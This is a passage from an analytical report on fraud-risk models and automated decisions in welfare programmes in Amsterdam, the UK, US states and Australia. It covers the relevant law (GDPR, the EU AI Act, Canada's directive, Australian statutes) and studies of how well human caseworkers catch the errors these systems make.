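To correct the bias, the city's data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to files that had merited investigation and more to files that had not, and they did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. But when the city tried the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications in mid-2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the earlier bias. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The model sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that merited investigation.

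Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained the reversed bias. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants.

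Amsterdam had also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. After the pilot ended, the city went back to relying on them. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, which is a fair question about bias. The city still had good grounds to stop using Smart Check, because the system had also failed to reduce investigations, its main purpose. But the city still had to address its caseworkers' bias, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the subject.

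### The models behind Universal Credit checks

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, and a model scores these requests for fraud risk. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a campaign group's account of internal documents, reports that the model scores almost a million advance claims a year. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* dates the model to 2021–22 and reports that similar models have been piloted for undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing.

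The review process has some good safeguards. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the employee who checks a request does not see a risk score or know that the model sent it. The department also mixes in requests from a random control group. These measures make it harder for staff to defer to the score or assume that everyone in the queue is suspect. Using the random cases as a baseline, the department judges the model about three times as effective at finding fraud risk. That ratio alone does not show what share of flags are correct, because tripling a baseline rate of 3% gives 9%, while tripling 20% gives 60%.

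The department has been less open about fairness. The legal charity Public Law Project used freedom of information law to obtain an internal analysis from February 2024, which found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The department then promised to publish its analysis, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

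The published version, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares how often the model refers each group with how often staff then refuse the advance. If a group has both more referrals and more refusals per referral, the department takes this as a sign that the model is finding real fraud. Claimants under 35 fitted that pattern. The model also referred some older groups more often, but staff refused a smaller share of those referrals. It referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, though staff refused the same share of referrals in both groups. A larger share of all non-UK nationals therefore faced a needless check, which is the measure Amsterdam prefers.

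The department found "minimal concerns" of discrimination but decided to retrain the model. The evidence is too thin to support such a reassuring finding. Too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions, so age was the only legally protected characteristic the analysis covered. Its accuracy test is also circular because it counts every refusal as a correct referral, so the model's measured accuracy improves even when an employee wrongly refuses someone.

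IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that a body monitoring citizens' rights looked into possible discrimination against certain nationalities in the handling of advances. The body sought assurances from the DWP and, in August 2026, listed the matter as past, with no further action.

In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That answer can be literally true and still leave out the Advances model, which scores almost a million requests a year, because the model sends requests to an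 employee who decides on payment.

Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether existing claims are accurate. The department again said that staff would make all decisions. Unlike advances, which are one-off payments, these reviews affect people who already live on the benefit and may have to prove again that they qualify.

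### Food aid and the price of an error

A change in federal funding is pushing US states towards similar tools. The federal government used to pay the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports a national error rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year and cites a Brookings estimate that 35 states could have to pay. At those rates, a state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year would owe between $100 million and $300 million, so spending $1 million on software looks cheap by comparison.

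Several states have bought systems that flag possible fraud or errors. Michigan's MiCARA uses AI together with fixed rules to look for mistakes before staff approve a case. In three months it reviewed 17,500 cases and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or about $9 per review. Officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that ranks cases by risk. Its supplier, SAS, reports that the system helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. Nevada says the system has not led to wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia expects to have the same software fully running by early 2027.

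Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning. Democratic lawmakers questioned the plan in a letter, accepting that the state had to act urgently but calling the technology "relatively unproven" (WLRN, *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI*, 2026).

Payment errors include underpayments as well as overpayments, and most are unintentional. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes an application process full of confusion and accidental mistakes. A tool that catches a mistyped wage before the first payment can spare a family a repayment demand. It could also identify people who receive too little.

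However, the funding rule gives the state a reason to prefer refusals, even though a caseworker makes the decision. The main error rate does not count eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away, because the government measures those mistakes separately. If a caseworker is unsure about a flagged claim and wrongly approves it, the state's error rate rises and may cost it millions, while a wrongful refusal leaves the main rate unchanged.

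### What a human decision leaves untouched

Michigan says that "the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision". Amsterdam made the same point about Smart Check. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch algorithm register, describes one employee who checks whether a flag deserves investigation, a second who investigates and a third who decides, and calls this "meaningful human intervention".

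Experiments on deference have tested how well people catch a system's mistakes. Suppose the reviewers in the invented agency caught them all and made every final decision correctly. They would refuse only claims that were wrong and clear all 9,700 people whom the model wrongly flagged, but those people would still have gone through a check they did not need.

How much a flag matters depends partly on how long it delays payment. DWP's figures are encouraging, since the median payment took only one day longer when the model flagged a request that staff then approved. But the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and it excludes people whom staff wrongly refused. Delay is a bigger danger where claimants can't reach a caseworker. Santa Cruz (2026), in *More Than 770,000 Children Are No Longer Receiving SNAP Benefits*, reports that the share of applicants who could not get through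 to a worker on Massachusetts's assistance line rose from 61% to nearly 81%. If a flag there led to a request for more documents, a family with a question about the request would probably struggle to get an answer in time to keep its food aid.

An investigation can also do harm that a favourable decision does not repair. Investigators searched one Rotterdam mother's laundry and asked her intimate questions in front of her children, and an official review later upheld her complaint. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser in Amsterdam, said that more than half of the city's investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, and that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people". Many of those investigations began with a caseworker's suspicion, so software is not the only source of this harm. But a model can quickly expose more people to it, as happened when the Smart Check pilot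 increased the number of investigations despite all three human steps.

Selective scrutiny is the hardest problem for reviewers to correct because they mostly see the files that the model flags. Suppose two claimants each forget to report the same small gift, and the model flags only one of them. A caseworker correctly reduces her benefit, while the other claimant keeps the full amount. If the model tends to flag young parents, they will lose money for mistakes that go undetected in other people's files. The results may then go into the next set of training data, as they did in Rotterdam, and make young parents look even riskier. Random checks, like those in DWP's control group, can reveal this pattern if the agency looks for it.

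The Court of Justice of the European Union recognised part of the problem in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The best defence of risk models is that the alternative may be more intrusive. Before it had the Advances model and other data-driven controls, DWP required every Universal Credit claimant to attend an appointment before it would pay an advance. A model that lets most people skip such a check helps them, even if many of its flags are wrong. This defence holds only if the agency checks fewer people. DWP now plans to add up to 3,000 counter-fraud staff, and if an agency uses extra staff to work further down a ranked list, it reaches claims that are less and less likely to contain an error.

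Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes a decision about all claimants at once. In the invented agency, the stricter setting spares 7,760 people a needless check and lets 600 more errors through. Caseworkers decide what happens to each file in the queue, but not how long the queue is or who is in it. Amsterdam asked a council of benefit recipients and advocates about Smart Check. In March 2022 they told the city to abandon it, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and its elected councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

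## Which decisions the law reserves for a person

Michigan and Amsterdam both chose to promise that a person makes the final decision, but in many places an agency can lawfully leave it to software, depending on the kind of law that applies. Under European data protection law, it matters whether a person took part in the decision. Under the EU's AI Act and Canada's federal directive, it matters how much harm a system could do. American food aid rules and Australian benefit statutes are mainly about which official has the power to decide. A demand that Ana repay part of her supplement could require a person's decision under one of these laws and not under another.

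### Whether a person took part

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Granting, refusing, cutting or reclaiming a benefit clearly has legal effects.

An organisation may still automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. Benefits agencies rely mostly on legal authorisation, since someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. This weakens the article's protection for claimants, because it guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the decision only when an organisation relies on a contract or consent, and leaves legislators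 to choose the safeguards when an agency relies on a statute.

Dutch law, for example, exempts automated decisions that an agency needs to make to carry out a public task, unless they rely on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. An agency can therefore issue a routine child benefit decision without involving an official. German social law allows fully automated decisions if nothing about the case calls for an official. The agency must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the program would have missed. If someone like Ana writes that her former partner has moved out but still appears on the population register, the agency can't ignore her explanation just because the form has no field for it.

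An agency might also try to avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker approve whatever the software proposes. The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 made this harder. Under that ruling, a score counts as an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. The case began when a rejected loan applicant asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to explain the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no remedy, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, had not formally made a decision.

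Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a program that a public employment service had developed. The program estimated job seekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups, which affected the help they would get. A lower court had found that there was no automated decision because advisers made the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment because the advisers might in practice be following the program's estimate.

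It is less clear how the ruling applies to fraud flags. The DWP employee who checks a request for a Universal Credit advance does not see the risk score, so he can't draw strongly on it when he refuses payment. The model does determine which requests get the extra check, but the check typically adds a delay of one day, which a court may not regard as a significant effect. Rotterdam's home visits were far more intrusive, so a claimant there would have had a better argument that the score itself was a decision.

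The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with a looser rule, which generally lets organisations automate significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so they matter more for disability benefits than for a check on wages. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". A caseworker approving every file unread should not count as meaningful involvement. Ministers can make regulations about what does count, which gives the government some power over a rule that its own benefits agency has to follow.

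The EU may also amend the GDPR. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that disagreement over the content of a wider reform package had delayed a vote due on 29 June.

All of these rules can fail to protect claimants from a bad decision if a person was involved in making it. In Colorado, caseworkers issued the final decisions, so the state could have argued that none was solely automated, even though the rules in the system were wrong. Claimants would also struggle to prove that a caseworker's approval was a formality, because the best evidence is how long staff spend on each file and how often they disagree with the system, and the agency holds those records.

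### How much harm a system could do

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their use. Its high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system can be high-risk even if an official makes the final decision. Developers can avoid the classification if their system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. A tool that sorts scanned letters could therefore be exempt, but a model that scores claimants could not. It is arguable whether a model that only selects claims for checking evaluates eligibility, and agencies that use such models have an interest in saying it doesn't.

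Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Another article requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The AI Act does not require a person to decide each benefits claim. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such requirement for benefits. Under the Act, an agency could refuse claims automatically while trained staff monitored the system and stepped in when they saw a problem, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still prevent this.

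These duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending regulation has moved the start date for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits model that an agency bought in 2025 could therefore run for about five years before the Act's oversight rules applied.

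According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, the official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and the bodies that will assess systems were not ready. None of the 11 changes the guide lists affects Article 14 or the category for benefits, but one weakens a duty to train staff. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they only have to take measures to support it. This is unfortunate for agencies that rely mainly on caseworkers to recognise when the system is wrong.

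A more basic limit is the Act's definition of AI, which the preamble says excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging and many of the programs that calculate eligibility today would probably fall outside this definition. If so, public authorities would have no duties under the Act for the kind of software behind several of the worst failures.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids this problem because it covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including simple rules. It applies to most federal departments. Before using a system, a department must answer a questionnaire on topics such as the stakes for the people affected and the kind of data involved. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, where the effects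 are moderate at most and probably reversible. At levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision.

This comes closer to actually reserving decisions for people than anything in the AI Act. But departments score their own systems and can subtract points for strong safeguards. The level is also set for the system as a whole rather than for each claimant. A department could reasonably decide that withholding a small supplement for a month has moderate, reversible effects, but if Ana misses the rent and loses her flat, paying her later will not get it back. The directive does not bind the provinces, which run social assistance.

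In the United States, the federal government has asked more of its own agencies than of the states that run many benefit programmes. The federal health department published a plan with sensible but non-mandatory recommendations for state and local agencies (HHS, 2024). The department put tools that recommend eligibility decisions in the same high-risk group as tools that make them, and warned against work targets that leave too little time for meaningful review. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the plan in January 2025.

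A memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 requires federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal where AI is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. It covers the Social Security Administration, for example, but not a state's SNAP office. Some states have their own rules. Connecticut's 2023 law requires state agencies to keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess them for unlawful discrimination, but it does not reserve benefit decisions for people.

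### Who holds the power to decide

SNAP has an older safeguard that does not mention AI. Federal rules allow only a state agency's merit staff to interview applicants and certify them as eligible. Merit staff are public employees whom the agency hires and keeps for their ability, with protection from political pressure. Contractors and volunteers may help people apply but cannot certify them. So when Michigan says its eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision, it is partly describing federal law.

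The rule keeps decisions with public employees rather than a supplier's staff, but an employee can comply by approving a result she has no time to check.

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows that this kind of rule can coexist with automation. States may delegate eligibility decisions only to government agencies whose staff are employed under merit rules, but they must also renew people's coverage from existing data where possible, and many use software to do this. In 2023, federal officials found that some systems were checking whole households instead of each person, so children who still qualified could lose coverage because the state needed more information about a parent. The errors occurred even though the right agencies held the power to decide throughout, and nearly 500,000 people in about 30 states were due to regain coverage.

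Australian statutes deal with the same problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's. By 2024, national legislation contained 46 provisions that let computers make administrative decisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a University of Technology Sydney submission (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026). Legislators had added these provisions one at a time, many without safeguards. Treating the decision as the official's prevents her from disowning it, but she may be legally responsible for thousands of decisions she has never seen.

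### Australia's unlawful jobseeker cancellations

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows the dangers of this approach. It penalises job seekers who fail to meet requirements such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that, for more than two years, the agencies running it had unlawfully cancelled people's income support.

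A job seeker who misses a requirement without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. If so, the person enters a "Penalty Zone", where they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, the agency cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. According to the Ombudsman, job seekers on this payment already live below the poverty line.

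Until April 2022, the law required the decision-maker to reduce or cancel the payment of someone who had persistently failed to meet requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the word "must" in the law to "may". An officer now had to consider whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether a penalty was appropriate. For example, the officer could decide not to stop the payment of someone who missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up that afternoon.

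The agencies changed neither the software nor the procedure. When an officer rejected a job seeker's excuse and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment at once. The officer could not choose a different outcome and did not consider whether to do so. The cancellations affected 964 people before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was responsible for the policy, paused them in July 2024. Another 45 people then wrongly lost payments automatically under a different section of the law.

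The Ombudsman traced the error to misunderstandings while DEWR was preparing the bill. DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. DEWR later said that nobody had designed the amendment to support automated decisions. Services Australia noticed that the bill would remove "must" and said it was "critically important" to discuss the change. After a meeting, DEWR repeated that the bill would support existing practice, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

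Quality checks did not find the problem either. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, and both agencies reviewed decisions. But the Ombudsman found no adequate check of whether the software followed the law, so an unlawful program could have passed these tests by applying its business rules accurately.

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter pointed out the risk. The department received draft advice on it in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July. The Ombudsman thought the department should have acted well before then, and wrote that it appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it.

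The European laws probably would not have prevented these cancellations. An officer had considered each person's excuse, so the agencies could have argued that the decision was not solely automated. The software applied rules that people had written, so it would probably have fallen outside the AI Act. In Australia, section 6A of the social security administration law makes DEWR's secretary responsible for a computer's decision by treating it as the secretary's own, but the secretary had not considered the circumstances of any of the 964 people. The cancellations were unlawful because they broke a more basic principle of administrative law, that officials who have discretion must consider how to use it.

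The 2022 law also required the secretary to issue a framework of digital protections covering natural justice, freedom from bias and other safeguards. More than three years later, the secretary still had not issued one. DEWR had delayed it to fit in with wider government work on automation, but the Ombudsman reasonably replied that the department could have adopted a framework and revised it later. The Point (2026) reported that after a second Ombudsman report in December 2025, the government announced A$44 million for the scheme, mostly for "human decision-makers". More staff will help only if the agencies let them decide whether a penalty is appropriate.

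### The disability insurance law of 2026

The Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating discretion, because courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. In August 2026, Parliament expressly allowed some automated discretion in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. According to NDIS (2026), Parliament passed the amendments on 19 August and the Governor-General signed them the next day. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed computers to exercise discretion.

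According to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme must issue a standard operating procedure that lists circumstances and the result that must always follow from them. For example, the answer is yes if A, B, C or D is present, and no if E, F, G or H is present. A person decides any other case. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect. A program might approve a request for an assistive device, for instance, if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the applicant's existing plan.

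This is a reasonable way to speed up approvals. It is riskier for refusals, because the program checks only for circumstances that somebody thought to list. If Australia used such a procedure for jobseeker penalties, for example, the computer might cancel the payment after every third failure without an accepted excuse. A person whose third failure was to miss a morning appointment and come in the afternoon would meet that objective test, so the program would not send the case to an officer.

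For now, the law lists only a few provisions for automation. They cover grouping supports in older plans and handling payment claims, including rejecting claims that arrive late or would exceed a person's funding. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, too many to handle by hand. The minister can add other provisions through an instrument that Parliament can disallow, and the government is considering adding the age and residence conditions for joining the scheme. Decisions to recover debts are not on the initial list. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) describes late amendments that give participants notice of a debt, 28 days to respond, and an explanation if the agency decides to recover it.

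Brennan and colleagues wanted Parliament itself to approve each use of automation and to allow automated discretion only where it clearly benefits the person. They pointed out that every example of automation in the original memorandum was a rejection. The government did not adopt their proposal, which closely resembles the idea of letting systems grant claims automatically but leaving refusals to people.

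The law treats each automated action as the chief executive's own, so existing rights to merits review still apply. It does not create a right to review for decisions that lack one. The chief executive can also replace an automated decision that is not "correct or preferable", but cannot delegate this power. The memorandum presents the ban on delegation as a way to ensure the highest level of oversight. Brennan and colleagues object that it will cause delays and that nothing obliges the chief executive to consider a request. They are right to worry about delays, because if a program decided all 660,000 daily claims and got only one in 10,000 wrong, the chief executive would have 66 decisions to correct every day.

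The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what the law allows. If a decision already requires a notice, the notice must also say that a computer acted. A breach of either duty does not make the decision invalid, but courts can still review it. The government's reason for keeping such decisions valid is that people depend on the payments, and a procedural mistake could otherwise put thousands of payments in legal doubt. That is a good reason to protect payments but a weaker one to protect rejections, since a claimant would then have to show that the rejection itself was unlawful and not just that the agency had failed to test its software.

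In July, the government agreed to publish certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). This gives disability organisations a chance to find circumstances a procedure has missed, though a week is very little time. The law will be independently reviewed in 2029.

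The law's safeguards also do not cover every program that shapes a decision. An agency generally needs no special authority for software that only makes calculations or recommends a result to an official. In September 2025, the government announced a new way to assess people's support needs, in which staff would interview each person using a tool called I-CAN, which would then produce a funding plan. Brennan and colleagues report that staff could not amend the plan and could only request another assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said that I-CAN was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that involving a person makes a system less automated only if that person has real power over the result. Their definition is more useful for claimants, and it would also cover the tool that Australia already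 uses in aged care.

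## How well human reviewers catch a system's errors

A caseworker with full power to change a result still has to notice that it is wrong. Laws that require human involvement mostly rest on the assumption that a trained person will notice. Researchers have tested this assumption, but seldom on the people who decide benefit claims. Much of the research on automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits and hospitals, and the research on how officials use risk scores comes mainly from criminal courts and child welfare.

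*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias produces. An error of commission is acting on a wrong result despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker cuts Ana's supplement because of a false income match although her payslips are in the file. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, Ana might be underpaid for months because no program looks for underpayments.

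People can also trust a system too little. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and it typically begins when someone sees the system make a mistake. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, where a person could in principle know the right answer, and most evidence of aversion comes from forecasts. Benefits agencies both establish facts, such as whether a former partner has moved out, and make forecasts, such as the Austrian program's estimates of job seekers' chances of finding work.

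### Right and wrong advice about food aid

The most direct evidence on benefit rules comes from an experiment with 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave each caseworker 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions were difficult because they covered topics where auditors commonly find mistakes in SNAP cases.

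Thirty-one caseworkers answered on their own. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question, and the text of the suggestion appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had set every suggestion in advance so they could control how many were wrong, from none to 21 out of 45.

| Share of suggestions that were right | Share of questions caseworkers answered correctly |
|---|---|
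| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average, but the averages combine the effects of correct and wrong suggestions. To separate them, the researchers compared answers to 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers got 38% of these right on their own, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly. Accuracy on these fell from 75% to about 30%, which means many caseworkers gave up an answer they would have got right. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

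These figures also indicate how accurate a chatbot has to be before it does more good than harm. Let b be caseworkers' accuracy without advice, c their accuracy with correct advice, and w their accuracy with wrong advice. The chatbot raises their overall accuracy if the share of its suggestions that are right is greater than:

(b − w) / (c − w)

This threshold is about 36% for all 35 questions and just over 80% for the easy ones, where b is 75%, c is 85% and w is about 30%. A chatbot that was right 75% of the time on both easy and hard questions would therefore help caseworkers with the hard ones but make them less accurate on the easy ones.

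Real chatbots are close enough to these thresholds for the difference to matter. Nava, a company that builds software for public services, had developed a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles. It answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% of a sample that the researchers asked in open-ended form. It may do better on easy questions, but an agency would have to measure that separately from its overall accuracy.

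The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often they agreed with better and worse chatbots. Years of experience made little difference to the caseworkers' scores.

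Staff also rejected a lot of good advice. Even when the chatbot was always right, they got 35% of the hard questions wrong. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust. Telling staff to be more sceptical would probably make them reject more good advice, while telling them to trust the chatbot more would leave them more exposed to its mistakes.

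These results may not apply to government eligibility workers. The participants help people apply for many programmes but do not decide claims, and only 4% said they were very familiar with the material. Government staff have more training in SNAP. The researchers also asked participants not to use Google or other tools, so the experiment tested whether they could recognise bad advice from what they already knew. A caseworker with a policy manual and enough time to read it might catch more errors.

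Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* also covers a 14-week pilot of the chatbot in ordinary use, during which caseworkers tended to use it less over time. The paper reports an average improvement in accuracy of 40%. This is consistent with the experiment, where average accuracy rose from 49% to 70%, a relative gain of about 43%.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty risk score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff respond to wrong results in real cases. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the children. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the call worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

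For a time, the model received some wrong data, often a zero where a family had a history with public services. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores staff should have seen. Their analysis covered 11,802 reports and excluded those the county had to investigate by law.

Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The visits mostly supported their judgement. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Families who should have been in the highest-risk group were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the call worker saw, even if it was more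 than 12 points too low.

Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families whom the system displayed as highest-risk and 57% of those it had put in that group by mistake, so they were somewhat more willing to override a mistaken alert. Some of the misclassified families may still have needed investigation, since a correct score could fall just below the cut-off and the call could contain worrying information. At lower scores, staff showed little sign of noticing when the model had overstated the risk. This result is more worrying for benefits agencies, because overstating the risk of fraud can lead to the investigation of an honest claimant.

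The same researchers re-examined the county's data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), this time with regression analysis. They found a slight tendency towards automation bias where staff needed a supervisor's approval, but staff overrode the tool appropriately in most cases. Racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller than they would have been if the county had simply followed the algorithm, but about the same as before the county introduced it.

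De-Arteaga and colleagues give several possible reasons why staff caught so many errors. The staff had heard the call and could look up the family's correct history in a separate database. They had also learned to assess families before the tool existed, which will not be true of people hired later. The researchers could not vary these conditions, so they do not know which ones mattered most.

The Allegheny results have another limit. The researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with correct data. Staff could often detect the effects of bad data, but the results don't show whether they could tell when a properly working model had misjudged a family. For benefits, the closest comparison is a caseworker who can open a claimant's payslips and see that the system has the wrong income. A caseworker who sees only a recommendation is more like the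 participants in Los Angeles.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and concentrated on extreme ones. If benefits staff do the same, a mistaken score will have the most influence when it is very high or very low.

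### Believing a system about some people and not others

Reviewers can also reject a system's mistakes about one group while accepting similar mistakes about another, which researchers call selective adherence. In one experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

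In a benefits office, a caseworker who saw the same evidence in two flagged files might therefore clear the Dutch applicant and refuse the migrant. The agency's overall override rate could look acceptable, and it would miss the problem unless it compared the rates for different groups.

Evidence from real decisions is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference between groups in how often Allegheny's staff overrode the tool. But they cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced the scores. Both settings differ too much from benefits work to predict from them what caseworkers would do, so an agency would need to check its own records.

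### Whether software improves the work

Reviewers might catch most of a system's errors and still make no better decisions than they would without it. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026) tested this with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. These adjudicators write follow-up questions to the worker and the employer when the two disagree about why a job ended. The researchers built a language model that suggested topics and drafted the questions. Each adjudicator worked on real past claims, using the model in alternate weeks. Six members of the agency's quality team and senior management then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

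All eight adjudicators found the model at least somewhat useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers saw no reliable difference in quality between the drafts adjudicators wrote with the model and those they wrote without it.

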